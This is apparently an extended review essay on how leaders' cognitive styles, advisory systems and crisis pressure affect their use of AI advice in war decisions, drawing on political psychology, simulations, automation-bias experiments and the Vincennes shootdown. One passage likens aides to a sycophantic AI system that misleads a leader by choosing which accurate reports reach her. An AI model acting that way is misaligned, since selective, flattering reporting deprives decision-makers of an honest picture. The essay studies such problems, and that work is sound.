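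Out of 1,000 such situations, the system would be working in 800. Attacks would follow in 40 of these, and the system would forecast 36 of them. It would also forecast an attack in 76 of the 760 situations without one, for a total of 112 attack forecasts. In the other 200 situations the system would be faulty and would forecast an attack 100 times. So 100 of the 212 attack forecasts would come from a faulty system, and the official should raise the chance that the system is faulty from 20 to 47 per cent. If it had forecast no attack, as she expected, she should have lowered that chance to about 13 per cent.

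A colleague who starts with the same trust in the system but thinks an attack 60 per cent likely should conclude from the same forecast that the chance of a fault is only 18 per cent. Both officials are judging the system by whether it agrees with them, and they are right to do so if each has good grounds for the initial estimate. This matters most when people get no feedback, like some of the students whom Jones and colleagues tested, because they may have little to judge a system by except whether its claims seem plausible.

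Even if the sceptical official discounts the forecast, she should still raise her estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 to 19 per cent. In the example, 41 of the 212 forecasts would precede a real attack (36 from a working system and 5 from a faulty one). If a missed attack would be four times as bad as a needless mobilisation, 19 per cent is almost enough to justify mobilising.

She would also be wrong to discount the same forecast again because she now thinks the system is 47 per cent likely to be faulty. Her estimate of 19 per cent already allows for a possible fault, so a second discount would count the surprise twice and lower the estimate to about 11 per cent. Officials who repeatedly revisit an unwelcome warning, trusting its source a little less each time, could end up dismissing it without learning anything new.

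Agreement can also be misleading, because it is good evidence of a system's accuracy only if the official's view and the system's forecast are based on independent information. If both rely on the same outdated images, they will agree whether or not they are right. People may tend to overlook this. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which participants agreed more with an AI system that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors looked strange.

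Discounting AI advice makes most sense when the official has information that the system lacks, such as a private assurance from the neighbour's defence minister. People are not especially good at recognising these situations. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

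A rational sceptic and a selective one can therefore respond to a single forecast in the same way, but they treat welcome forecasts differently. The rational sceptic doubts a forecast according to how improbable it was given the evidence, so she would also question an improbable forecast that suited her. The selective sceptic asks for the dates of the satellite images only when the forecast is unwelcome. Researchers could look for this difference by giving officials equally surprising forecasts, some welcome and some not, and recording which ones they check.

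## How leaders of different styles use human advisers

Presidents and prime ministers almost never take part in experiments like these. The closest evidence on how they would use AI advice is how they have used advice from people, which scholars reconstruct from minutes, memoirs and speeches. Most of this evidence concerns American presidents. None of them filled in a questionnaire for these studies, so scholars inferred their cognitive styles from how they worked and spoke.

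### Advisory systems

The political scientist Alexander George argued that presidents build advisory systems to suit their cognitive style, their attitude to conflict among advisers, and their sense of efficacy, or how competent they feel at a given kind of work. Another scholar, Mitchell, adds how much control they require. A president who prefers reading and dislikes arguments will probably want short papers in which the staff have already settled their differences, while one who learns by questioning people will want advisers in the room.

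George used three types of system Richard Tanner Johnson described in 1974. In a formalistic system, specialists send their work up a hierarchy and the president decides from summaries. In a competitive system, the president gives rival advisers overlapping tasks and lets them argue. In a collegial system, the president and a small team debate the problem as colleagues. In *Presidential Decision Making*, Pfiffner (2005) lists Eisenhower and Nixon as formalistic, Franklin Roosevelt as competitive and Kennedy as collegial. In the invented border crisis, a formalistic leader might see the AI system's 70 per cent estimate as one line in a summary. A competitive leader might get a rival estimate from another ministry, and a collegial leader might hear six people argue about the satellite images.

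Scholars still use the typology. *The Executive, the Magistrate, and the Maverick* (da Vinha and Dutton, 2021) applies it to George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. But a president's advisory system may not reflect the president's style. Pfiffner describes research showing that a hierarchy under a chief of staff has become the standard way to run the White House, and that people in Washington criticise presidents who depart from it. A president may therefore have a formal system because others expect one.

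George (1972) also argued, in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, that the best system is one in which leaders manage disagreement among officials so that it becomes useful debate. Leaders must make sure that someone argues for each serious option and compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, such as information and access to the president. They must also watch for malfunctions. George identified nine, including cases where advisers settle their differences privately and present a unanimous recommendation, and cases where the president depends on a single channel of information.

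George wanted the president's national security adviser to manage this process as a "custodian", without recommending policies, defending them in public or carrying them out. An official who favours a blockade will find it hard to give the case against it a fair hearing. George acknowledged that crises make multiple advocacy harder just when leaders need it most.

The best-known evidence for this kind of debate is a comparison of two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954 Eisenhower had his advisers argue in front of him and decided against sending ground troops. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson discouraged debate and escalated the war. The contrast fits George's theory, but the situations also differed, since the United States was much more deeply involved by 1965. Eisenhower might have stayed out even without the debate.

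Multiple advocacy may not suit every leader either. Pfiffner cites research by Paul Kowert suggesting that "open" presidents such as Eisenhower work best with conflicting opinions, while others, such as Reagan, are more comfortable with consensus and a small circle. Mitchell objects that prescribing multiple advocacy assumes presidents can adapt to a system that doesn't fit them. If they can't, they may keep the formal debates and make the real decisions elsewhere.

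### Scoring a leader's words

Advisory systems reveal cognitive style only indirectly, so psychologists also score what leaders say and write for integrative complexity. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain the scale, which runs from 1 to 7 and combines differentiation (recognising several legitimate views) with integration (connecting them). These invented statements show what each main level might look like:

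| Score | What the passage does | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Takes a single view | "They have moved two brigades, so they are going to attack." |
| **3** | Recognises different views without connecting them | "They may be planning an attack. On the other hand, they hold exercises there every spring." |
| **5** | Connects the views, for example through a trade-off | "Mobilising would protect us from an attack but could provoke one if this is an exercise, so we must weigh the two dangers." |
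| **7** | Explains the connections with a general principle | "Armed neighbours see each other's precautions as threats. Mobilising may therefore deter an attacker but alarm a neighbour who is only exercising, and a step we can quickly reverse limits both dangers." |

Coders give 2, 4 or 6 to passages that only hint at the next level. They usually score at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each person and period, one at a time, and average the results. To qualify, coders must produce scores that correlate at .85 or more with an expert's. Phrases such as "on the other hand" can alert coders to differentiation but don't by themselves justify a 3. The score also doesn't depend on what the person wants to do, so a hawk and a dove can both score 5.

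A leader's integrative complexity score reflects both habit and circumstances. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 but only 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when his army was running out of men and supplies. His score rose again as soon as he had decided to surrender. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than 30 years of research, therefore treats integrative complexity as a temporary state and calls the stable trait behind it "conceptual complexity". Only the stable trait is a cognitive style in the usual sense. To measure the trait, researchers need texts from many situations, because a single crisis speech may mostly reflect the crisis.

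### Crises that ended in war and crises that did not

*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977), the most influential study of this kind, scored diplomatic messages from five crises for integrative complexity. The crisis of 1914 and the Korean crisis of 1950 led to war, while the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended peacefully. Between the early phase and the climax, leaders' complexity fell in the crises that led to war, but held steady or rose in the others.

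With only five crises, there is a one in ten probability that the two largest falls in complexity would occur in the two wars by chance. A companion study, *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, gives the pattern some support. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) scored United Nations speeches about the Middle East and found lower complexity in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, except in Soviet speeches.

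Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that simple thinking causes wars. A leader who has already decided to fight has less reason to discuss the other side's point of view. Before surprise attacks, complexity falls among the attacker's leaders but not the victim's, which fits this explanation. The crisis itself may also affect both what a leader says and how he or she responds. For example, a leader whose ships have just come under fire may speak bluntly and retaliate because of the attack. In *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, Morrison (2023) studied leaders of three great powers and found that those with lower complexity responded more drastically. The link was no longer significant once he accounted for how grave the threat was and whether the crisis had begun with violence.

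Morrison's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, tested two opposing theories on American, British, and Russian or Soviet leaders since the nineteenth century. One is that complex leaders avoid violence because they are better at finding a settlement, and the other is that simple leaders avoid it because they seem resolute and deter attacks. Morrison found that lower complexity went with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which favours the first theory. Complexity had no significant link with who started the violence or how well the crisis turned out for the leader's country. A computer program did the scoring, which made the large sample possible but may have made the scores less accurate. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, concluded that a faster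 method lost enough accuracy to justify using human coders when the aim is to forecast how a crisis will end.

### Problems with judging leaders from texts

Leaders often deliver words that someone else wrote, so their speeches may not reflect how they think. Suedfeld and colleagues reply that leaders choose writers who think like them and heavily edit important statements, and that comparisons of public statements with personal letters have found no significant difference. Their reply is much more convincing for leaders who write or edit a lot than for Japanese prime ministers, whose officials write their speeches.

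Leaders may also speak more simply than they think. A prime minister who sees both sides of a border dispute might sound rigid to convince the neighbour that she won't give way. If so, the complexity of her statements should fall in public but not in private. Suedfeld and colleagues report that two studies found such a difference and three did not. A fall in complexity may help a foreign ministry predict what she will do, whatever the reason for it, but it is poor evidence of how she would treat an adviser.

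The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how a difference in information can look like a difference in cognitive style. Among Kennedy's inner circle, the complexity of people's thinking rose as the group weighed its options, then fell as those options closed off. It did not fall for John and Robert Kennedy, who knew about a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey later in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. They may have been better at coping with pressure, or they may have known of a way to end the crisis that most of the others didn't.

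Hindsight is another difficulty, because scholars know which decisions turned out badly and may look for simple thinking behind them. In 1979 Tetlock found that public statements were less complex in crises that the psychologist Irving Janis had classified as "groupthink", in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Later research reclassified some of those crises. Complex thinking is also not the same as good judgement. Neville Chamberlain was a more complex thinker than Hitler at Munich in 1938, but Hitler outmanoeuvred him.

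A few studies link complexity to the use of advisers. Suedfeld and colleagues cite Kowert's finding that open presidents, who consulted more people and considered more options, lost less complexity in crises. *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises* (1994) examined ten episodes in 1938 and 1939 and found that British leaders' complexity rose as they moved from groupthink towards multiple advocacy. Perhaps complex leaders seek out more advice, but leaders who have just heard several opinions also have more to mention in a speech. If the advice produces the complexity, a ministry could get some of the benefit by bringing more views into its meetings, without changing its leader.

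### Complexity, control and briefings

In *The President and His Inner Circle*, Preston (2001) tried to predict how presidents would use advisers by combining complexity with other traits. He profiled them using political psychologist Margaret Hermann's technique, which counts words instead of scoring the structure of an argument. For example, "possibly" counts towards complexity and "absolutely" counts against it. Hermann prefers to analyze spontaneous interview answers, where speechwriters have less influence.

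Preston classifies presidents by their cognitive complexity, need for power and previous policy experience. He expects presidents with a high need for power to make decisions themselves and those with a low need to delegate more. He also expects complex presidents to seek varied information and less complex ones to be satisfied with fewer views. Kennedy and Johnson both wanted control, but only Kennedy scored high on complexity, so Preston would expect him to have searched more widely for advice, even though both men kept the final say. The distinction between seeking advice and delegating decisions matters for AI because a leader could consult a system constantly without ever letting it decide.

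Preston then compared his predictions with archives and interviews with former advisers, using one foreign policy episode for each of six presidents. The profiles and archives are partly independent sources, which is a strength of the method. But with six cases and three traits, almost every president differs from the others in several ways at once. Preston also knew the history before he made his predictions.

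Intelligence officers have adapted their advice to presidents' habits without a theory of cognitive style. In June 1961 the CIA created the President's Intelligence Checklist for Kennedy, who found the existing reports unsuitable. The Checklist was short, plainly written and small enough to fit in his pocket. Johnson liked it less, and in December 1964 the agency replaced it with the President's Daily Brief, delivered in time for his evening reading. Nobody knows whether these changes improved either president's decisions. A shorter briefing also leaves more to the judgement of the people who choose its contents.

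### How staff would filter AI advice

According to *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), AI systems are already beginning to influence governments' decisions about going to war. But a head of government will usually see an AI assessment only after several officials have handled it. At the US State Department, a document goes through a "clearance process" in which different offices agree on the department's position. Jager (2023) argues in *American Foreign Policy Decision-Making at the Agency Level* that this process tends not to produce the best policies.

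In the border crisis, the AI system might report a 70 per cent chance of an exercise and note that half its images are two days old. An analyst rewrites the estimate as "probably an exercise", another office cuts the warning about the images to save space, and the minister's aide tells her the experts aren't worried. If she then does nothing, an observer might conclude that she relies too much on AI, even though she never saw the system's estimate or its warning.

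Like a sycophantic AI system, an aide can mislead a leader by choosing what she sees, even if every report is accurate. Suppose an AI system produces 100 assessments of a neighbouring state, 30 of which point to hostile intentions. An aide who distrusts that state forwards all 30 but only half of the other 70. The leader sees 65 assessments, and the share pointing to hostile intentions rises from 30 to 46 per cent.

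There is good evidence that advisers' own views affect what leaders hear. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues studied the records of 2,685 American foreign policy meetings between 1947 and 1988. They used a model trained on a survey of foreign policy leaders to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from biographical facts such as party and military service. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th. Hawkish advisers also talked more about threats and violence and less about diplomacy.

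Presidents seemed to want this advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, they asked others for information or opinions in about a third of their contributions, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some disagreement. When the advisers in a meeting were more hawkish on average, presidents made more conflictual decisions, even after Jost and colleagues accounted for the president's own hawkishness. The researchers could not assign advisers at random, so some of this link may reflect whom presidents chose to invite.

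Hawkishness is a belief about the use of force rather than a cognitive style, and the meetings took place before AI advice existed, but cognitive style could plausibly affect staff in a similar way. An aide with a high need for closure might turn a range of probabilities into one firm conclusion, and an avoidant aide might forward the AI's text unchanged to avoid blame for the wording. Researchers could test this by giving many aides the same AI assessment and comparing the summaries they write for a minister.

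### AI, groupthink and the power of agencies

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which specialists in technology and the region discussed a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and predict the consequences, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts present. The assistant's advice became one more opinion to consider, and might have slowed the discussion down.

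Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI system could weaken groupthink by suggesting options nobody had considered or by challenging a plan everyone likes. It could also strengthen groupthink if people trust it too much. One participant compared having the system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since junior analysts might hesitate to contradict either. These are informed opinions from one workshop, not measurements. The participants were experts discussing a hypothetical system, and they didn't have to advise a president.

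AI can produce false agreement even if nobody feels intimidated. Suppose a minister asks five advisers whether an attack is coming, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if all five take their answer from the same AI system, which is right 70 per cent of the time, they will all agree but still be right only 70 per cent of the time. The minister may well feel more confident in the second case.

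An AI system can also change which advisers have influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agencies with the most money to build the best systems, and the systems to reflect their developers' assumptions. A defence department's system might therefore recommend different actions from a foreign ministry's, and run on more computing power and data. George wanted presidents to correct this kind of inequality in resources. His rule about the custodian also suggests that officials who control the leader's AI system should not argue for one of the options.

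Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI should complement human judgement in a nuclear crisis, not replace it. According to Scimex's summary of their argument, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, AI can offer an unemotional perspective, analyse data and help leaders consider an opponent's possible motives. But it can't experience fear or trust, which affect how leaders decide. Its lack of fear may be an advantage when advisers are too frightened to imagine a peaceful explanation for the other side's moves. Those advisers would still relay its output to the leader, though, and they might leave that explanation out.

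## What time pressure, high stakes and unfamiliar AI change

Officials who are frightened or have only minutes to decide may use advice differently than they would on an ordinary day. There are two plausible but opposite predictions about how a crisis affects cognitive style.

### Habit or situation

The habit prediction is that pressure makes style matter more, because people who have no time to think fall back on their habits, and habits differ. An official who likes to check things keeps checking, while a colleague who likes matters settled takes the first firm answer. Two findings already described loosely fit this prediction. Officers with an avoidant style had more stress hormone in their saliva during a test, and "open" presidents lost less integrative complexity in crises than others did.

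The situation prediction is that a crisis makes cognitive style matter less, because urgency and procedure lead everyone to act in similar ways. Psychologists call a situation "strong" when the right action is so clear that personality hardly affects what people do. A red traffic light is one example, and rules of engagement might be another. Kruglanski's theory could also support this prediction, because if time pressure raises everyone's need for closure, people who differ in calm conditions may become more alike.

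The invented figures below give the percentage of officials who accept an AI system's recommendation without opening the evidence behind it.

| | Officials who want a firm answer | Officials who tolerate ambiguity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm conditions** | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| **Crisis, if habit dominates** | 80 | 45 | 62.5 |
| **Crisis, if the situation dominates** | 63 | 62 | 62.5 |

Both predictions allow the average to rise from 45 to 62.5 per cent. They differ only in the gap between the two groups, which grows from 10 points to 35 under one and shrinks to 1 under the other. A study that reports only how professionals behave on average in a crisis therefore can't show which prediction is right, however large it is.

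"Pressure" also covers several conditions that may have different effects. A short deadline leaves people less time to check the AI's advice, while high stakes give them more reason to check it. An unfamiliar system may make them reluctant to act at all.

### Professionals facing unfamiliar AI

Christopher Whyte, a homeland security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals for *Bolts from the blue*. He compared a crisis without AI, one in which AI supported decisions, and one in which it had authority to make them. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, professionals who had AI as a tactical aid behaved much like people in a traditional crisis. When AI was in charge of several things at once, they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. The summary doesn't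 include the size of these effects or the number of participants, so it's unclear whether the hesitation was slight or disabling.

Whyte attributes the hesitation to several uncertainties that accumulate when a tool is new. People don't know what it can do, who commands it, or who is morally responsible for what it does. He doubts that exposure to the technology alone would remove these uncertainties. This makes the hesitation seem fairly reasonable, since an official who doesn't know whether she may overrule a system has good reason to ask first. If the system only advises, nothing happens while she waits for another report, but a system with the authority to act may carry on without her.

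*Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports a study of national security decision-makers from across the United States. Participants who saw AI tools shape important developments in a crisis were wary of overstepping and unwilling to be assertive. Those who had no AI, or had it only as a limited aide to human analysts, did not show this restraint. The strength of the effect depended on how much training participants had.

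Whyte has also studied AI as a threat rather than as an adviser. He put nearly 700 American, British, German and Slovenian professionals in homeland security or emergency management through a simulation of a foreign government interfering in an election. One group faced human hackers, another faced hackers who had some AI help, and a third learned that a "strategic" AI program was running the whole attack. The VCU Wilder School reports that the third group tended to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more intelligence, while the other two mostly responded as they had been trained to.

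A few participants, who believed AI could eventually replace their whole profession, did the opposite. When they faced the AI-run attack, they took risks and rushed ahead against their training. Whyte connects this to the "Great Machine" theory, his term for a misplaced faith that a single technology will transform everything, as when people in the 1930s expected radio waves to produce death rays.

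This result counts against the simplest version of the situation prediction, because people in the same emergency behaved in opposite ways. But they were separated by a belief about AI, which is not a cognitive style, since careful, analytical people and impulsive people could both conclude that AI will replace their profession. Whyte also couldn't assign people to hold this belief, so those who held it may have differed in other ways, such as how secure their jobs were. And people who are reckless when AI attacks them may not be reckless with AI advice.

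### Whose analysis, and whose accident

Two survey experiments on American national security experts come closer to testing how people use advice. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that experts were less likely to take military action in a crisis between states when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. The experts also judged an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. They thought retaliation was more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

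The first finding is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion, because a hypothetical crisis has no known right answer and the experts may have been right to hold back. Together, the two findings also show that AI has no single effect on how willing professionals are to use force. An expert might be slower to start a war because her own side's warning came from an AI system, but quicker to escalate one because the enemy's drone malfunctioned.

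Research on consumers suggests that having to act is part of the reason for such caution. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, people generally prefer human advice when they must act on it, but value AI and human advice equally when they are only bystanders. For example, they were more likely to adopt a health plan recommended by a human, but rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they didn't have to follow one. If officials are similar, a survey that asks them to rate an AI assessment will overstate how readily they would mobilise an army because of it.

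### Random advice about whether to kill

Members of the public seem much less cautious. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 135 American undergraduates, and then 423 adults online, to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

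The robot gave random opinions, disagreeing with the participant in half the rounds whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and they never learned whether anyone's answers were correct.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed their identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
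| **Accuracy before the robot's opinion** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Accuracy after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answers about 98 per cent of the time and became more confident. The robot's appearance made little difference. The students trusted a life-sized robot in the room no more than the same robot on a screen. Among the online adults, a talkative humanoid changed people's minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements, and a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box did so in 65.1 per cent. Human-like features may therefore make AI slightly more persuasive, but most of the effect remained without them.

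Switching was a serious mistake, but it followed fairly sensibly from the false belief that the robot was better at the task. The online adults rated the robot's ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85 on a five-point scale. Someone who doubts her own answer, like the radar operator who was only 60 per cent sure, should switch when a source she believes to be more accurate disagrees. People who rated the robot more intelligent also switched more often, but they gave these ratings after the task, so the direction of causation is uncertain, as it was for trust in AI in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

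Participants were more willing to change their minds about enemies than about civilians. Among the online adults, the odds of reversing the decision about firing were about 2.3 times as high for people who had first seen an enemy as for those who had first seen an ally. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people are less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to hold back. That would fit the restraint of the national security experts, but participants who disliked firing would have produced the same pattern even without the robot's advice.

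The experiment shows less about crises than its subject suggests. Participants could study the final photograph for as long as they liked, and nobody did a harmless version of the task for comparison, so the results can't be attributed to time pressure or high stakes. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not very stressful. They suggest that real danger could make people trust such systems more, because it takes mental effort to remember that a machine that talks like a person isn't one. This is a reasonable guess, but the professionals in Whyte's simulations became more hesitant, and they had more to lose from a mistake than students earning course credit.

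### The *Vincennes*

The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* faced the pressure that these experiments lacked when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it.

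Aegis measured each aircraft's position, speed and altitude and picked up its transponder signals, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out. An operator labelled this one "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast. The system's data were correct and consistent with an airliner. They showed a steady climb and a transponder code in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis never displayed the word "civilian", so the crew had no such classification to reject.

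About three minutes after the airliner took off, the crew's identification officer saw a military code on a device separate from Aegis and reported a possible F-14 fighter. He had selected the airliner on the device as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by the Iranian air force, and the device kept receiving signals from the airfield after the airliner had flown away. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. This was closer to relying too much on a machine than to rejecting one, because most of the team believed a single reading that Aegis never confirmed.

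Then, in the last half minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Aegis showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the report on the console in front of him, but he passed it on without doing so. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable, much as a minister might trust an aide's summary of an AI assessment.

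The captain, Will Rogers, was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks. He had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large screens he was watching could not show altitude as it changed. When an officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had said he would engage at 20 miles, but he held his fire at that distance, which gave him about another minute and a half.

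The investigators concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the combat system. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings.

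Their disagreement can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose Rogers had put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent before the last report, and that 60 per cent of attackers would be descending at that distance but only 5 per cent of airliners that had just taken off. A report of a descent should have raised his estimate to about 97 per cent, and a correct report of a climb should have lowered it to about 50. Crowe is right that the error changed nothing if Rogers would have fired at anything above 40 per cent, but Crist is right that it killed 290 people if Rogers needed 60 per cent.

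Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer's mistake was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced he was watching an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. That sounds like an extreme case of the reinterpretation of advice described earlier. But the investigators also thought he might have confused the figures for range and altitude. The crew's memories didn't settle the question, since several members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only after the missiles had hit it.

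The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft and decided that it was no threat. He reasoned that it would not pass close to his ship, that it was giving off no radar signals, that F-14s were not much of a danger to ships, and that earlier flights had been harmless. The two captains might have decided differently because of their situations, not because one had a calm cognitive style and the other an aggressive one. The aircraft was flying towards the *Vincennes* and past the *Sides*, and only the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle.

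Crowe's view of the case is close to the situation prediction. He argued that even without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that any captain would have had to treat it as a threat. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs he had an interest in clearing the crew, but the rules and the deadline did leave little room for personal habits. Press reports of the inquiry, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, blamed the sailors. But the Pentagon planned both to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests of their readiness for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

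### Which prediction fits better

None of these studies seems to have measured cognitive style. Whyte looked at training, experience and beliefs about AI, and Holbrook and colleagues asked people what they thought of the robot and of automation. The experiments varied what the AI did, or who had analysed the intelligence, but did not compare people under pressure with similar people who were not.

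The evidence leans slightly towards the situation prediction. Professionals as a group became more hesitant when AI had authority and more restrained when it had analysed the intelligence, so the system's role clearly matters whatever people's cognitive styles. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with a 30-second limit, need for cognition was not reliably linked to following the chatbot's advice. But the average could shift under either prediction, and the participants who rushed ahead against their training show that people still respond differently in a crisis.

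A proper test of whether pressure changes how officials with different cognitive styles use AI advice would need roughly 3,100 officials, more than four times as many as in Whyte's study of AI-run attacks. This assumes that researchers sort officials into two styles, put half of each group under pressure, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap between the styles' acceptance rates. It also assumes that about half of the officials accept the advice. Researchers could manage with fewer by testing each official in both a calm and a hurried exercise, with different scenarios so that nobody remembers the answers.

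## Training and experience among officers and officials

Armed forces spend years teaching officers how to check information and make decisions, so what looks like an officer's cognitive style may result from training. The two are hard to separate, especially when people choose their own training.

Suppose a defence ministry offers a voluntary course on AI, then tests 200 officials, half of whom took it. Officials with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking, catch 70 per cent of an AI system's errors and the others catch 30 per cent, whether or not they took the course. But the course attracted more officials with a high need for cognition, who make up 80 of the 100 who took it and 30 of the 100 who didn't. Those who took the course will therefore catch 62 per cent of the errors and the rest 42 per cent, and the ministry may conclude that the course works even though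 it had no effect.

Now suppose only the course matters, so that people who took it catch 70 per cent of the errors and everyone else catches 30. With the same enrolment, officials with a high need for cognition would catch about 59 per cent and the others about 39. A researcher who measured only cognitive style would find this 20-point difference and wrongly attribute it to style. To avoid both mistakes, researchers need to measure style and training together, and ideally assign people to the course at random. Research on officers has mostly measured their knowledge of AI, or compared them with civilians, and left out cognitive style.

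### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people who know a little about AI would rely on it too much. They expected people with no knowledge of it to be wary, and people with a lot to know when to check it. Beginners would be overconfident, in line with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They tested this on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

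Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right.

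Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, based on factual knowledge, familiarity with the topic, and practical experience such as programming. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score changed their answer in 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale.

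The fall is less certain than these figures make it appear. The model predicts the odds of changing an answer from a person's background score, *b*. It adds 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*² to the logarithm of the odds, and this amount peaks when *b* is about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the model's downward slope describes only a small minority. The 16 per cent figure appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. The raw averages support the theory somewhat better, since they peak near the average score of 0.23 and fall among people with more background.

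The curve also shows only how often people changed their answers, not whether they were right to change them. But Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that knowledge improved judgement. Among participants who had done badly when practising, accuracy with the algorithm's help rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to want help. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Learning that the algorithm had been extensively tested made people with above-average trust in AI noticeably more willing to change their answers, but had little effect on people who trusted AI less.

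### Cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were in their early twenties or younger. Their main analysis of errors used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because the harder ones included pictures with a feature completely hidden, which made the advice impossible to check.

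| | Cadets | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice (% of easier rounds with AI advice)** | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| **Followed wrong advice (adjusted % of rounds with wrong advice)** | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| **"Algorithm aversion" (% of easier rounds with AI advice)** | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| **Correct answers in practice (%)** | 77 | 52 |
| **Average AI background score (0 to 1)** | 0.41 | 0.25 |

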